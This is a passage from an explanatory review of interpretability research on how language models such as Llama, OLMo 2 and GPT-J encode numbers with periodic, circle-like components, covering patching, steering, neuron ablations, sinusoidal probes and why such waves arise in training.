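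In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, so 14 or 114 in this example. The patch never raised the probability of a month. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, yet patches from them produced different numbers. A twelve-month circle puts 3 and 15 at the same point, so it could not have produced this difference. This is the clearest sign that Llama adds first and converts the sum to a month afterwards.

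The same patch helps to explain Llama's errors, such as its wrong answer to "twenty months after October", where the correct sum is 30. On month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, the patch still exposed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many of its mistakes must therefore come from turning a correct sum into a month.

Base-ten waves would produce the "echo" at 114, because their periods all divide 100. The sums in the month questions never exceed 36, and the researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it answers them.

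Patching also worked in the other direction. When the researchers moved the answer to "6 + 8 =" into any month question, the later layers tended to turn 14 into February. Accuracy peaked at 40% or more on all three calendar and clock tasks, and for months it roughly matched the model's own accuracy on sums of that size. The prompt for the plain sum mentions no month, so the conversion to February must happen after layer 18.

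The results for weekdays were less clear. Patches from weekday questions into sums gave numbers that were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiment described below, counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, worked best. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

The two numberings may be the same. With Monday as 5, Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the following Monday is 12. The steering on weekdays used only waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which have the same values at 10, 11 and 12 as at 0, 1 and 2. This would explain why both numberings worked, but not why the count starts at 5.

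### Steering months with probes trained on sums

If layer 18 holds a number, the periodic components that earlier studies found for plain addition should also control the answers about months. The researchers trained probes on sums of two numbers from 1 to 199 to predict the sine and cosine of the total for every period from 1 to 150. They singled out periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the base-ten periods already found in GPT-J and GPT-2-XL. The signal was clearest for periods up to 20 and more diffuse for longer ones. The same probes showed circles with these base-ten periods on month, weekday and hour questions.

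To steer the model toward a target sum n′, they turned each circle of period T to the angle 2πn′/T. For example, "four months after March" has a sum of 7 and the answer July, so turning the circles to the angles for 6 should produce June. They steered periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and also periods 20 and 50 for months and hours. They steered period 100 only for plain sums.

Averaged over all the questions, the probability moved to the intended month, day or hour. This transfer is strong evidence because the probes had never seen a month or a weekday, so they could not have learned directions specific to the calendar. But the researchers had to make a large edit, multiplying the radius of each circle in the original activation by 10. Even then, the results varied by question. Steering worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but mostly failed on "Three months after January".

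A factor of 10, like Levy and Geva's factor of 19, probably pushes activations far outside their normal range, where a direction that matters little in ordinary use could have a large effect. But a large push alone would not produce June when the target is 6 and May when it is 5, so the later layers do read information from the angles. Because the factor is so large, it remains unclear how much of the ordinary answer depends on these circles. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, the interpretability company whose researchers worked on the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

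### The 28 neurons

Llama's gated neurons each multiply two readings of the activation h, taken with a gate vector g and an up vector u, and write the product along a down vector d:

output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. To find the neurons that write the answer, Feucht and colleagues measured what fraction of each down vector's length lies within the answer directions from the alignment search. With 16 answer directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, a random vector would score about 0.06. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for plain sums, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's MLP.

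Twenty-six neurons passed for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these except one hours neuron were also among the 28 for sums. This overlap is informative because the researchers ran the alignment search separately for each task.

To test the group of 28 neurons, they switched off either those neurons or all the others in layer 18. They also reversed the sign of the group's activations. The table covers steps of up to one cycle, and sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

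| Task | Intact | Only the 28 left on in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | The 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

These 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution, and all four tasks depend on them. They are only part of the mechanism, because the other layers stayed intact in every test and the model still answered half of the hour questions correctly without the 28. Setting a neuron to zero is also a harsher edit than it sounds, since at least one of the 28 always has a negative activation. Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, though some of these were already hard for the model. Llama named the right month for a baby's birth 19% of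 the time with the neurons and 13% without them.

The neurons fall into groups by period. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all questions with the same sum, it rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron writes along the probe directions for its own period, and the groups write at right angles to one another. The neurons that passed the threshold for sums but not for months or weekdays all have long periods, as expected if the month and weekday tasks need only small numbers. The set of 28 probably lacks some long-period neurons, because when only those 28 were left on, most of the new errors in plain sums occurred when both numbers were large.

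Two neurons handle odd and even sums and push in opposite directions. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours. Six other neurons have a period of 5. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors they write add up to one that points close to the position for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. No single neuron gives that angle, so if examined individually, these neurons could be mistaken for the separate rules that Nikankin and colleagues described.

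The gates also offer evidence on where a model multiplies information from the two numbers, a question left open for GPT-J's helix. On the hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons read mostly the starting hour with one vector and mostly the number of hours with the other. In one of them, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up vector responds when the number of hours has a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Multiplying the two readings combines the inputs, which is the kind of step the Clock algorithm requires. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not check whether the products match the trigonometric identities, and because on plain sums all 28 neurons read both numbers with both vectors.

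### What remains of the weekday circle

Feucht and colleagues' results are consistent with the earlier finding that moving a day around its circle changes the answer. The model may read the day from the circle at the day's own token and convert it to a number before layer 18. Feucht and colleagues did not trace that conversion or the one from 14 back to February. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, not ones such as "four months before July". Mistral 7B could still add weekdays by rotating around the circle, as Engels and colleagues suggested.

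The circle also seems less continuous than its shape suggests. Engels and colleagues had found that Mistral 7B places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

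Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the day's activation halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. They also used the difference between late and early times to find a direction outside the circle's plane. A push of the same size along that direction moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

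They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In web text, after they removed the shift that context adds equally to all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Seven points would be enough either to look up a day's number or to rotate by whole days, so this result doesn't show which method the model uses. The patches that distinguished 3 from 15 in Llama 3.1 8B are better evidence for that.

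## Sinusoidal probes that read the exact number

Zhu and colleagues could not recover exact numbers with linear probes, and suggested that the models might encode numbers imprecisely or that the probes might have the wrong form. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation with a probe built from sine and cosine waves.

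They studied the input embeddings of models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it has 1,000 number embeddings.

An ordinary classifier can't work here. It learns separate weights for each possible answer, so it can recognise 375 only after training on the embedding for 375, and then there is no second embedding for 375 to test it on. Kadlčík and colleagues got round this by giving the probe a fixed description of every number in advance. The description s(n) is a list of sines and cosines of n at a fixed series of frequencies. For an embedding x, the probe gives each candidate number n the score

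score(n) = (A s(n)) · (B x)

and chooses the candidate with the highest score. Training sets the matrices A and B, which both map into the same 100 dimensions. The waves for 375 depend only on the number, so a probe trained on other numbers can still work out where 375 should lie.

The researchers compared four probes by splitting the numbers into 20 groups and holding out one group at a time, so each probe was tested on numbers whose embeddings were not in its training data. In training, a probe had to distinguish only the training numbers, but in testing it had to choose among all 1,000.

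| Probe | How it reads the embedding x | Code it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·x + b, rounded to a whole number | Even spacing on a line |
| Logarithmic | exp(w·x + b) − 1, rounded | Logarithmic spacing on a line |
| Binary | Highest score, with s(n) as the binary digits of n | Binary digits |
| Sinusoidal | Highest score, with s(n) as waves | Periodic components |

The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate, and for all but a few models it read nearly every number correctly. In Llama 3 1B it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so the high scores depend on a real pattern in the embeddings.

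A linear probe would need a typical error of about a quarter of a unit, or an R² of about 0.999999, to get 95% of the numbers from 0 to 999 right.

Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts the finding that models encode numbers linearly, but the two studies probed different things. Kadlčík and colleagues probed number embeddings, while Zhu and colleagues tried to recover numbers of up to ten digits from the activations of models that read one digit at a time. The sinusoidal probe is also linear in the sense that each score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The result shows that one direction isn't enough to recover the exact value, but the embedding could still encode rough magnitude along a line in addition to the sinusoidal components.

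The result also does not show whether the model encodes numbers as waves or as decimal digits. The tens digit follows a stepped pattern that repeats every 100 numbers, and the matrix A can combine waves to approximate those steps. Kadlčík and colleagues compared their probe with one based on binary digits but not with one based on decimal digits, such as the circular probes of Levy and Geva.

### The exception, OLMo 2 32B

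The sinusoidal probe did badly on one model, OLMo 2 32B. The model's number embeddings show little of the regular rise and fall seen in the other models, and their spectrum lacks the few dominant frequencies. Yet the model is good at arithmetic. Its error rate when adding two numbers below 500 was 0.05%, lower than that of OLMo 2 13B (0.21%) or Llama 3 8B (0.24%). On subtraction, with numbers up to 999, its error rate was 0.37%, compared with 0.17% for the 13B model.

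Kadlčík and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that findings about periodic components, such as those from GPT-2-XL, apply to every model. They also list it as a limitation of their method, which works only when researchers already know the form of the encoding.

OLMo 2 32B, the exception, adds accurately without clear waves in its input embeddings, but it could still build them in its first layers. GPT-J does something like this, since the helix fits its activations much better after the first layer than at the embedding. Probing the later layers of OLMo 2 32B would show whether it does too.

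### Numbers in ordinary text

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier paper's, did probe later layers in a 2026 sequel, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, though not in that model. They tested six models from the same three families, and instead of bare numbers they used about 700,000 passages of text, including recipes, dated legal documents, medical codes and maths problems.

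They also tightened the probe. In the earlier version, A can combine many waves in each of its dimensions, so the probe doesn't enforce a strictly sinusoidal pattern. The new one allows each dimension k a single wave:

score(n) = Σₖ aₖ sin(fₖn + φₖ) × (B x)ₖ

Training sets each wave's strength aₖ, frequency fₖ and starting phase φₖ, so the researchers did not have to choose the periods in advance. They fitted a separate probe for every layer and tested each one on numbers absent from its training passages.

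Both sinusoidal probes read more than 80% of these numbers correctly in all but two cases, and more than 90% in most. In the model-by-model results for the stricter probe, nearly all the scores below 80% came from the first or last layer. The probe needed only a few waves in the middle layers, but in the first and last layers it spread the number over most of its dimensions. The researchers suggest that the number is harder to recover there because those dimensions also carry information about the surrounding language. The low accuracy in the first layer is still surprising, given how well Kadlčík and colleagues could read numbers from the embeddings that feed it.

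In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, while probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. Most experiments on number encoding use short, artificial prompts, so a direction that a probe finds in "a + b =" may partly reflect the prompt.

The researchers also tested the probe on numbers too long for one token, using news articles published after the models' training data ended. They tried to read every piece of a number from the activation at its last token. In Llama 3 1B, the probe recovered the piece just before the last with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the piece five tokens back. The activation at the last token therefore does contain earlier digits, as Levy and Geva assumed when they probed there, but only those from a few tokens back.

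The tuned lens, by contrast, is a general-purpose tool that translates an intermediate activation into the scores that the model would eventually produce. With it, the researchers could recover earlier number pieces no more than two tokens back, and only about half the time. The difference is partly because the tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, not to preserve a number that the model has already read.

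### How universal is the pattern?

Štefánik and colleagues describe number representations as "almost perfectly universal" across models. They offer three kinds of evidence, and each supports a narrower claim.

They first compared eight models by how each arranges its number embeddings relative to one another. The arrangements were more alike across models for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, both within and between model families, though the Phi models matched the others less well.

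They then ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength and found that the 63 strongest were the same in every model. They picked 63 because it was the largest cutoff at which all the models agreed, which makes the result less striking. The agreement is still meaningful, since random word pieces showed no comparable agreement at that cutoff.

They also trained a probe on one layer and applied it to the others. It worked well on nearly all of them except the first and last. A probe trained on every layer but one reached nearly 100% on the held-out layer when that was a middle layer. Much of this consistency comes from the residual stream, where a number's sinusoidal components persist unless a later layer overwrites them. Transfer between layers therefore shows that the encoding persists, but it doesn't show that each layer uses it.

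The claim also doesn't account for OLMo 2 32B, which is known to break the pattern. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware. The models they tested all have single tokens for 0 to 999 and were trained mostly on English text. The evidence supports a common pattern among small and medium models of this kind, but it doesn't cover models that read one digit at a time, such as Mistral 7B.

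### Misread numbers and wrong answers

If the waves encode the numbers that a model adds, a distorted wave pattern should cause mistakes. Kadlčík and colleagues checked how many wrong answers involved at least one number that the sinusoidal probe had misread.

| Model | Wrong sums | Share with a misread number | Wrong differences | Share with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
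| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The researchers say in their abstract that the precision of the embeddings explains a large portion of the errors. But the shares of wrong answers that involve a misread number need a baseline, because some would involve one by chance. If a probe misread a tenth of all numbers, 19% of random pairs would contain at least one misread number. Chance alone would also make the shares highest for the models that the probe reads worst, which is the trend that the researchers report.

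For Llama 3 1B, the four misread numbers are known, so the rate at which they would appear in wrong answers by chance can be calculated. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, which include only one of the four, the number 4. It appears in 0.4% of the possible pairs but in 4.6% of the wrong sums, about eleven times the rate expected by chance. The subtractions could include 4, 977 and 999, which appear in 0.6% of pairs and only 0.39% of the wrong differences. In this model, the link between misread numbers and wrong answers is clear for addition and absent for subtraction. For OLMo 2 13B, chance alone would give a share of 41% only if the probe misread nearly a quarter of the numbers, so some of that link is probably real too.

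Kadlčík and colleagues then tried to repair the four embeddings in Llama 3 1B. They froze the probe and adjusted only those embeddings until the probe could read them. On additions with one of the four numbers as an input or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. On multiplications, it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. They call the scale of the experiment anecdotal. They also don't report moving the embeddings the same distance in another direction, which would test whether the sinusoidal pattern caused the improvement.

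A misread number can also come from a flaw in the probe. Štefánik and colleagues tried their stricter probe on weekdays and months, training it on all but one and testing it on the one left out. In every model, it placed 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months correctly. It always missed the first item, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December, which were now first. They suspect the probe fails at zero.

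### Waves in the answer

Štefánik and colleagues also trained sinusoidal probes to read the correct result of a calculation at each layer. The probes succeeded more often when the model went on to answer correctly. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe for at least one layer could read the correct answer in 26.3% of the multiplication problems the model got wrong, and in 94.4% of the division problems it got wrong. These figures are generous because they count a success at any layer. The model also got only 5.9% of the division problems right, so its division errors may have little to do with how it encodes numbers.

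The researchers next took cases where a model answered wrongly and pushed its activation towards a vector that the probe reads as the correct answer. The best push for each layer and operation corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. Because the push supplies the correct answer, these corrections show that later layers can read a result from this code, but not whether an imprecise code caused the original mistakes.

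A cruder experiment removed, one at a time, the three layers after which the probe's reading got worse. Deleting layer 4 raised Llama 3.2 3B's multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, but deleting either of the other two did not help. In division, each of the three deletions reduced errors, by 27% to 64%.

### Giving a model the waves from the start

Probes show that a network's sinusoidal components contain the exact number, but not whether a network can learn to calculate with them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with their FoNE embeddings, which contain a sine and a cosine for each digit. A 38-million-parameter network trained from scratch on these embeddings outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, on addition, subtraction and multiplication.

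This is good evidence that periodic components carry enough information for a network to learn exact arithmetic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those components, though, because FoNE's single-token format may also have helped and the small network had only arithmetic to learn.

### Training a model towards its own circles

Llama 3.1 8B already represents numbers on circles, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that these circles help it add months. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether making the circles cleaner, without training the model on the answers, would improve its answers.

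They used questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with steps of up to 95 months. Numbering January as 1, they kept the 1,074 questions in which the starting month and the step add up to 96 or less. The model answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all the questions.

As a comparison, the researchers first trained the model in the usual way, on the correct months, using only questions with sums up to 24. They used a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Accuracy over all the questions rose to 71.9%. The circles also became cleaner. At layer 18, their R² rose on average by 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, compared with about 0.04 for other periods.

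They then trained a second LoRA on the circles alone. At the last token in layer 18, they took the circles for the starting month and for the number of months to add, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For each value v they set a target at the angle 2πv/T on an ideal circle, 1.45 times as large as the model's own. Training minimised

distance of each value's average position from its target + 0.3 × (relative spread − 1.25)²

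where the relative spread is the scatter of the points around their averages, divided by the scatter in the original model. The target of 1.25 allows somewhat more scatter than before, so the training made the circles larger by more than it let the scatter grow. Nothing in this objective mentions the sum or the month that answers the question.

With the best settings the researchers found for each method, accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary training. When they chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. Either way, the result supports the earlier account of how Llama adds months, because training that targets the circle would be unlikely to improve the model's answers if the model ignored it.

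But the circles alone are not enough. When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaned-up circles from a trained model into the original, accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than when they copied random directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so training on the circles must also have changed something else that the improvement depends on.

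Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 all repeat every 20 numbers, so the probe targets are identical for steps of 5 and 25 months. But 5 months after June is November and 25 months after June is July, so the supervised circles alone can't determine the answer. The model has to get the missing information from longer waves, a magnitude code or something unidentified.

Ordinary LoRA training at layers up to about 14 fixed most of the errors for sums from 25 to 36, while training at later layers did little. Todd and colleagues found this surprising, because the earlier study of months had suggested that some of the errors arise after layer 18, when the model turns a sum into a month. Representing the sum more clearly may make that later step easier.

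The second task was line breaking, which Gurnee and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.1 8B also represents the number of characters in the current line along a helix-like curve, and it placed line breaks 13.5 characters off on average. Ordinary training reduced this error to 4.6 characters, and training on an ideal helix reduced it to 7.3. When the model had five or more earlier lines to learn the width from, the errors from the two kinds of training were within 0.4 characters of each other.

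Copying the helix alone into the original model again barely reduced the error, to 12.9. The fit to the ideal helix was 0.69 before training, 0.73 after ordinary training and 0.93 after training on the helix, yet the model trained on the helix made larger errors than the one given ordinary training. A cleaner code helped in this task, but its cleanness did not determine the model's performance.

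## Why periodic components arise in training, and when a spectrum misleads

FoNE's designers built circles into it, but GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama developed theirs while learning to predict text. To find out where such components come from, Fu and colleagues first measured how common they are. They computed the spectrum of the number embeddings in transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in non-transformer language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. All had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

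The researchers found the same peaks without using a model. They counted how often each number token occurs in a large collection of web text, treated the counts for 0, 1, 2 and so on as a signal, and computed its spectrum. The peaks probably appear because people prefer round numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the numbers in training text as mostly round numbers, common dates and small integers. If every multiple of 10 occurs more often than its neighbours, the counts have a bump every ten numbers, and evenly spaced bumps produce equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Smaller bumps at 5, 15, 25 and so on strengthen the peaks at periods 5 and 2.5. Zhou and colleagues found peaks at nearly the same periods in GPT-2-XL's embeddings, but the counts have these peaks without any arithmetic being involved.

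### A stronger peak with a worse probe

To see whether a peak means that a model distinguishes last digits, Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer and trained linear probes to predict each number's remainder mod T from its embedding. Guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10, so they reported a chance-corrected score, Cohen's κ:

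κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

As a percentage, κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. The transformer scored 85 for T = 10, so the probe got about 87% of last digits right. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network that replaces ordinary attention with a running summary of the text, scored 78. The LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, had more power at period 10 than the transformer but stayed at chance for every T. A probe on the raw counts also stayed at chance.

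The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the counts, and the researchers suggest that its number embeddings capture little more than how common each number is. A plausible reason is that all of these models use one matrix for both embeddings and output, so a model predicts better if a common number's vector gives it a high score in most contexts. A direction that tracks how common a number is would have the same spectral peaks as the counts.

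### Why power at a period is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how a strong peak and a useless probe can go together. The power of a wave is its squared strength, added over all the entries of the embedding. For T = 10, they add the power of every wave that repeats every ten numbers, which means periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Call this total Φ. Next, sort the N numbers into groups by last digit r, and let μᵣ be the average embedding of a group and μ the average of all the embeddings. Then

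Φ / N = (1/T) Σ |μᵣ − μ|²

Φ therefore measures how far apart the ten group averages are and contains no information about the spread within each group.

If Φ is zero, the class averages coincide, so a logistic regression probe, like those in the paper, needs nonzero power to beat chance. The theorem is stated for every linear classifier, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and the odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, yet a cut at 0 sorts four of the six correctly.

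To show that power is not sufficient, the researchers constructed embeddings with a single coordinate. Every number is n = r + 10m, where m is the number of its block of ten, so 375 has r = 5 and m = 37. Its embedding is

e(n) = A·r + B·m

A sets the distance between neighbouring last digits, and B sets the distance between neighbouring blocks. Each group of numbers with the same last digit contains the same blocks, so B shifts all the group averages equally and does not affect Φ, which is 8.25 × N × A². But B determines whether the groups overlap. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, each group spans less than 3 units and neighbouring groups start 5 units apart, so a linear probe can classify all 1,000 numbers correctly. With B = 31, each group spans 3,069 units and the groups are thoroughly mixed. A linear probe with ten answers can divide the line into at most ten stretches, each with one answer.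 Any long stretch contains all ten last digits about equally often, so the probe classifies only about 11% of the numbers correctly.

The plain number line, e(n) = n, is the case A = 1 and B = 10. It has power at period 10 because numbers ending in 9 are on average 9 larger than numbers ending in 0, but no linear probe can correctly identify the last digit of more than 109 of the 1,000 numbers. A researcher who looked for peaks would not mistake this line for a code for last digits, because its power falls smoothly as the period shortens. The power at period 10 is 2,618, between 2,669 and 2,568 for the waves on either side.

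The theorem concerns power, so it supports weaker conclusions about peaks than it may seem to. Its proof requires B to be more than nine times A, which keeps the power at period 10 less than 25% higher than at neighbouring periods. The example with A = 5 and B = 31 falls outside that range and has a real peak, about 2.6 times as high as its neighbours. It is a number line with a small sawtooth added, 3.1n + 1.9r. The problem also arises in trained networks, as in the LSTM.

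Real embeddings have many directions, and a probe needs only one or a few in which the groups separate. For a direction v, the relevant quantity is

(variance of the group averages along v) / (variance within the groups along v)

A spectrum adds up power over all directions, so it doesn't show which directions carry the signal. In the LSTM, the best value of this ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Within each group of numbers, the variance was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest, and this scatter obscured the periodic signal. Fu and colleagues also derived upper and lower bounds on the best ratio from Φ and the scatter. For the LSTM, the upper bound is about 77,000 times the lower one, so even a precise measurement of Φ barely constrains how well the probe works.

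### What the training text contributes

The researchers then kept the transformer fixed and altered its training data. In some runs they limited how many number tokens the model could see together, and in others they cut the text into short windows. They also replaced each document's numbers with numbers that appeared one after another in other documents, which preserved the sequences of numbers but broke their link to the surrounding words. In the most extreme version, they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency.

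| Training data | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | About 0 |

The spectra were nearly identical in every run, so token frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks. A usable code for the last digit, however, depends on the text around numbers. Much of that code comes from nearby words, since a model never trained on two numbers together still scored 45. These words plausibly include ones that mark prices, which often end in 9, and estimates, which often end in 0.

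Fu and colleagues conclude that interaction between numbers adds a further signal. The evidence for this is less clear, because they limited how many numbers each text contained by splitting it halfway between them, so allowing eight numbers instead of one also gives the model more words. The window experiments show that longer context helps.

The original transformer scored 96 for T = 2 and 35 for T = 4, and was near chance for 3, 7 and 9. It scored 63.5 for T = 5, lower than for T = 10, even though the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. This is because digits with the same remainder mod 5, such as 2 and 7, sit at opposite points of a T = 10 circle. Their average is the centre for every remainder, so a linear probe for T = 5 can't use that circle and has to rely on the waves with periods 5 and 2.5.

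Larger models also encode remainders that play no part in decimal notation. In the embeddings of Llama 3 8B, a probe scored 99.8 for the remainder mod 3 but stayed near chance for mod 7. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the scores were 84 for mod 7 and 92 for mod 9. The earlier finding that GPT-2's embeddings have no readable remainder mod 3, 7 or 9 therefore doesn't extend to every language model.

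### Architecture and optimizer

Transformers and two newer recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, learned a usable code for the last digit with either optimizer. Muon scored higher than AdamW on the transformer (85 against 72) and Gated DeltaNet (78 against 70), but slightly lower on Mamba-2 (77 against 80). The optimizer therefore affects how cleanly a model separates last digits, even though the spectra barely differed.

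The LSTM failed specifically because it lacked residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total instead of replacing it. Adding them raised its score from chance to 85 for T = 2 and 39 for T = 10, and reduced the unevenness of the scatter from 8,569 to 1,048. Cutting the model from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. The LSTM was also smaller than the other models, with 232 million parameters, but residual connections add no parameters, so size can't account for the improvement.

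In the transformer, both the probes' accuracy and the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 rose gradually throughout training. By contrast, the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition generalised only long after it had memorised its examples. Fu and colleagues suggest that ordinary text keeps supplying new combinations of words and numbers, so a model trained on it has no fixed set of examples to memorise.

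### Why long additions produce circles

Training on arithmetic alone can also produce circles, but only some kinds of arithmetic do so reliably. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums up to 999, with one token for each number, the results depended on the starting point and on which of two optimizers they used. When they trained on numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer cuts into three-digit pieces, both optimizers led to sharp peaks and nearly perfect probes for T = 2, 5 and 10. A circular probe on the embeddings correctly predicted 84% of held-out last digits after training on the longer numbers and 11% after training on sums up to 999.

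The difference comes from sums that wrap around. When a model adds long numbers in pieces, each piece of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

When a model adds the pieces 700 and 600, it has to write 300 and carry 1 into the next piece. There is no token for 1300, so the model must treat 300 and 1300 as the same answer. They are far apart on a number line, but they are the same point on any wave with a period that divides 1,000, such as 2, 5 or 10. With single-token sums, the answer never exceeds 999, so nothing wraps around and a position on a line can be enough. The models also score each possible answer with the same vectors they use as embeddings, so the need to wrap around shapes the embeddings directly.

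*Context Staircase* (2026) followed number embeddings through training and found a similar contrast. In plain addition, sums that include a large number are larger on average, so the answers alone indicate each number's rough size, and the embeddings lined up in numerical order early in training. In modular addition, every answer is equally common whichever number appears. The early embeddings almost all pointed the same way, and a ring formed only late in training. Odd and even numbers also separated late in plain addition, after the line had formed, so a periodic component can emerge even when sums don't wrap around.

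The base of the number system determines which periods appear. After a model was trained on six-digit sums in base 15, probes were perfect for periods T = 3, 5 and 15. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which the remainder mod 15 is equivalent to a pair of remainders mod 3 and mod 5, just as the last decimal digit is equivalent to remainders mod 2 and mod 5. A model can then solve two small problems instead of one large one. In base 16 the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance, which the researchers attribute to 16 not splitting into smaller factors that share no divisor except 1. This explanation is incomplete, because 113 is prime and can't be split either, but Nanda and colleagues' network still learned circles for addition mod 113.

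### How co-occurrence turns into waves

The data experiments show that the company numbers keep matters, but not how it could give rise to a wave. Karkada and colleagues worked out the mathematics for word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings approximately reproduce the table

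Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry in the table is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The main directions of variation in the embeddings are the table's strongest eigenvectors, which are patterns over the words that multiplying by the table only rescales.

Now suppose that for the twelve months the entry depends only on the distance d between two months, with value C(d). Multiplying the table by a cosine that makes k turns a year gives

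Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The result is the same cosine multiplied by λₖ, and the same holds for the matching sine. The embeddings therefore contain cosine and sine pairs, which form circles with radii proportional to the square root of λₖ. For example, if C(d) starts at 1 and halves with each month of distance, λ is 1.98 for the wave that turns once a year, 0.98 for two turns and 0.61 for three. The once-a-year wave is the strongest, so a plot of the two main directions shows the months in order around a circle.

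Historical years don't form a cycle, but their embeddings have a similar structure. The embeddings follow an open curve whose coordinates are waves that don't complete a whole number of turns. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve for the years 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about the fighting disturb the even pattern.

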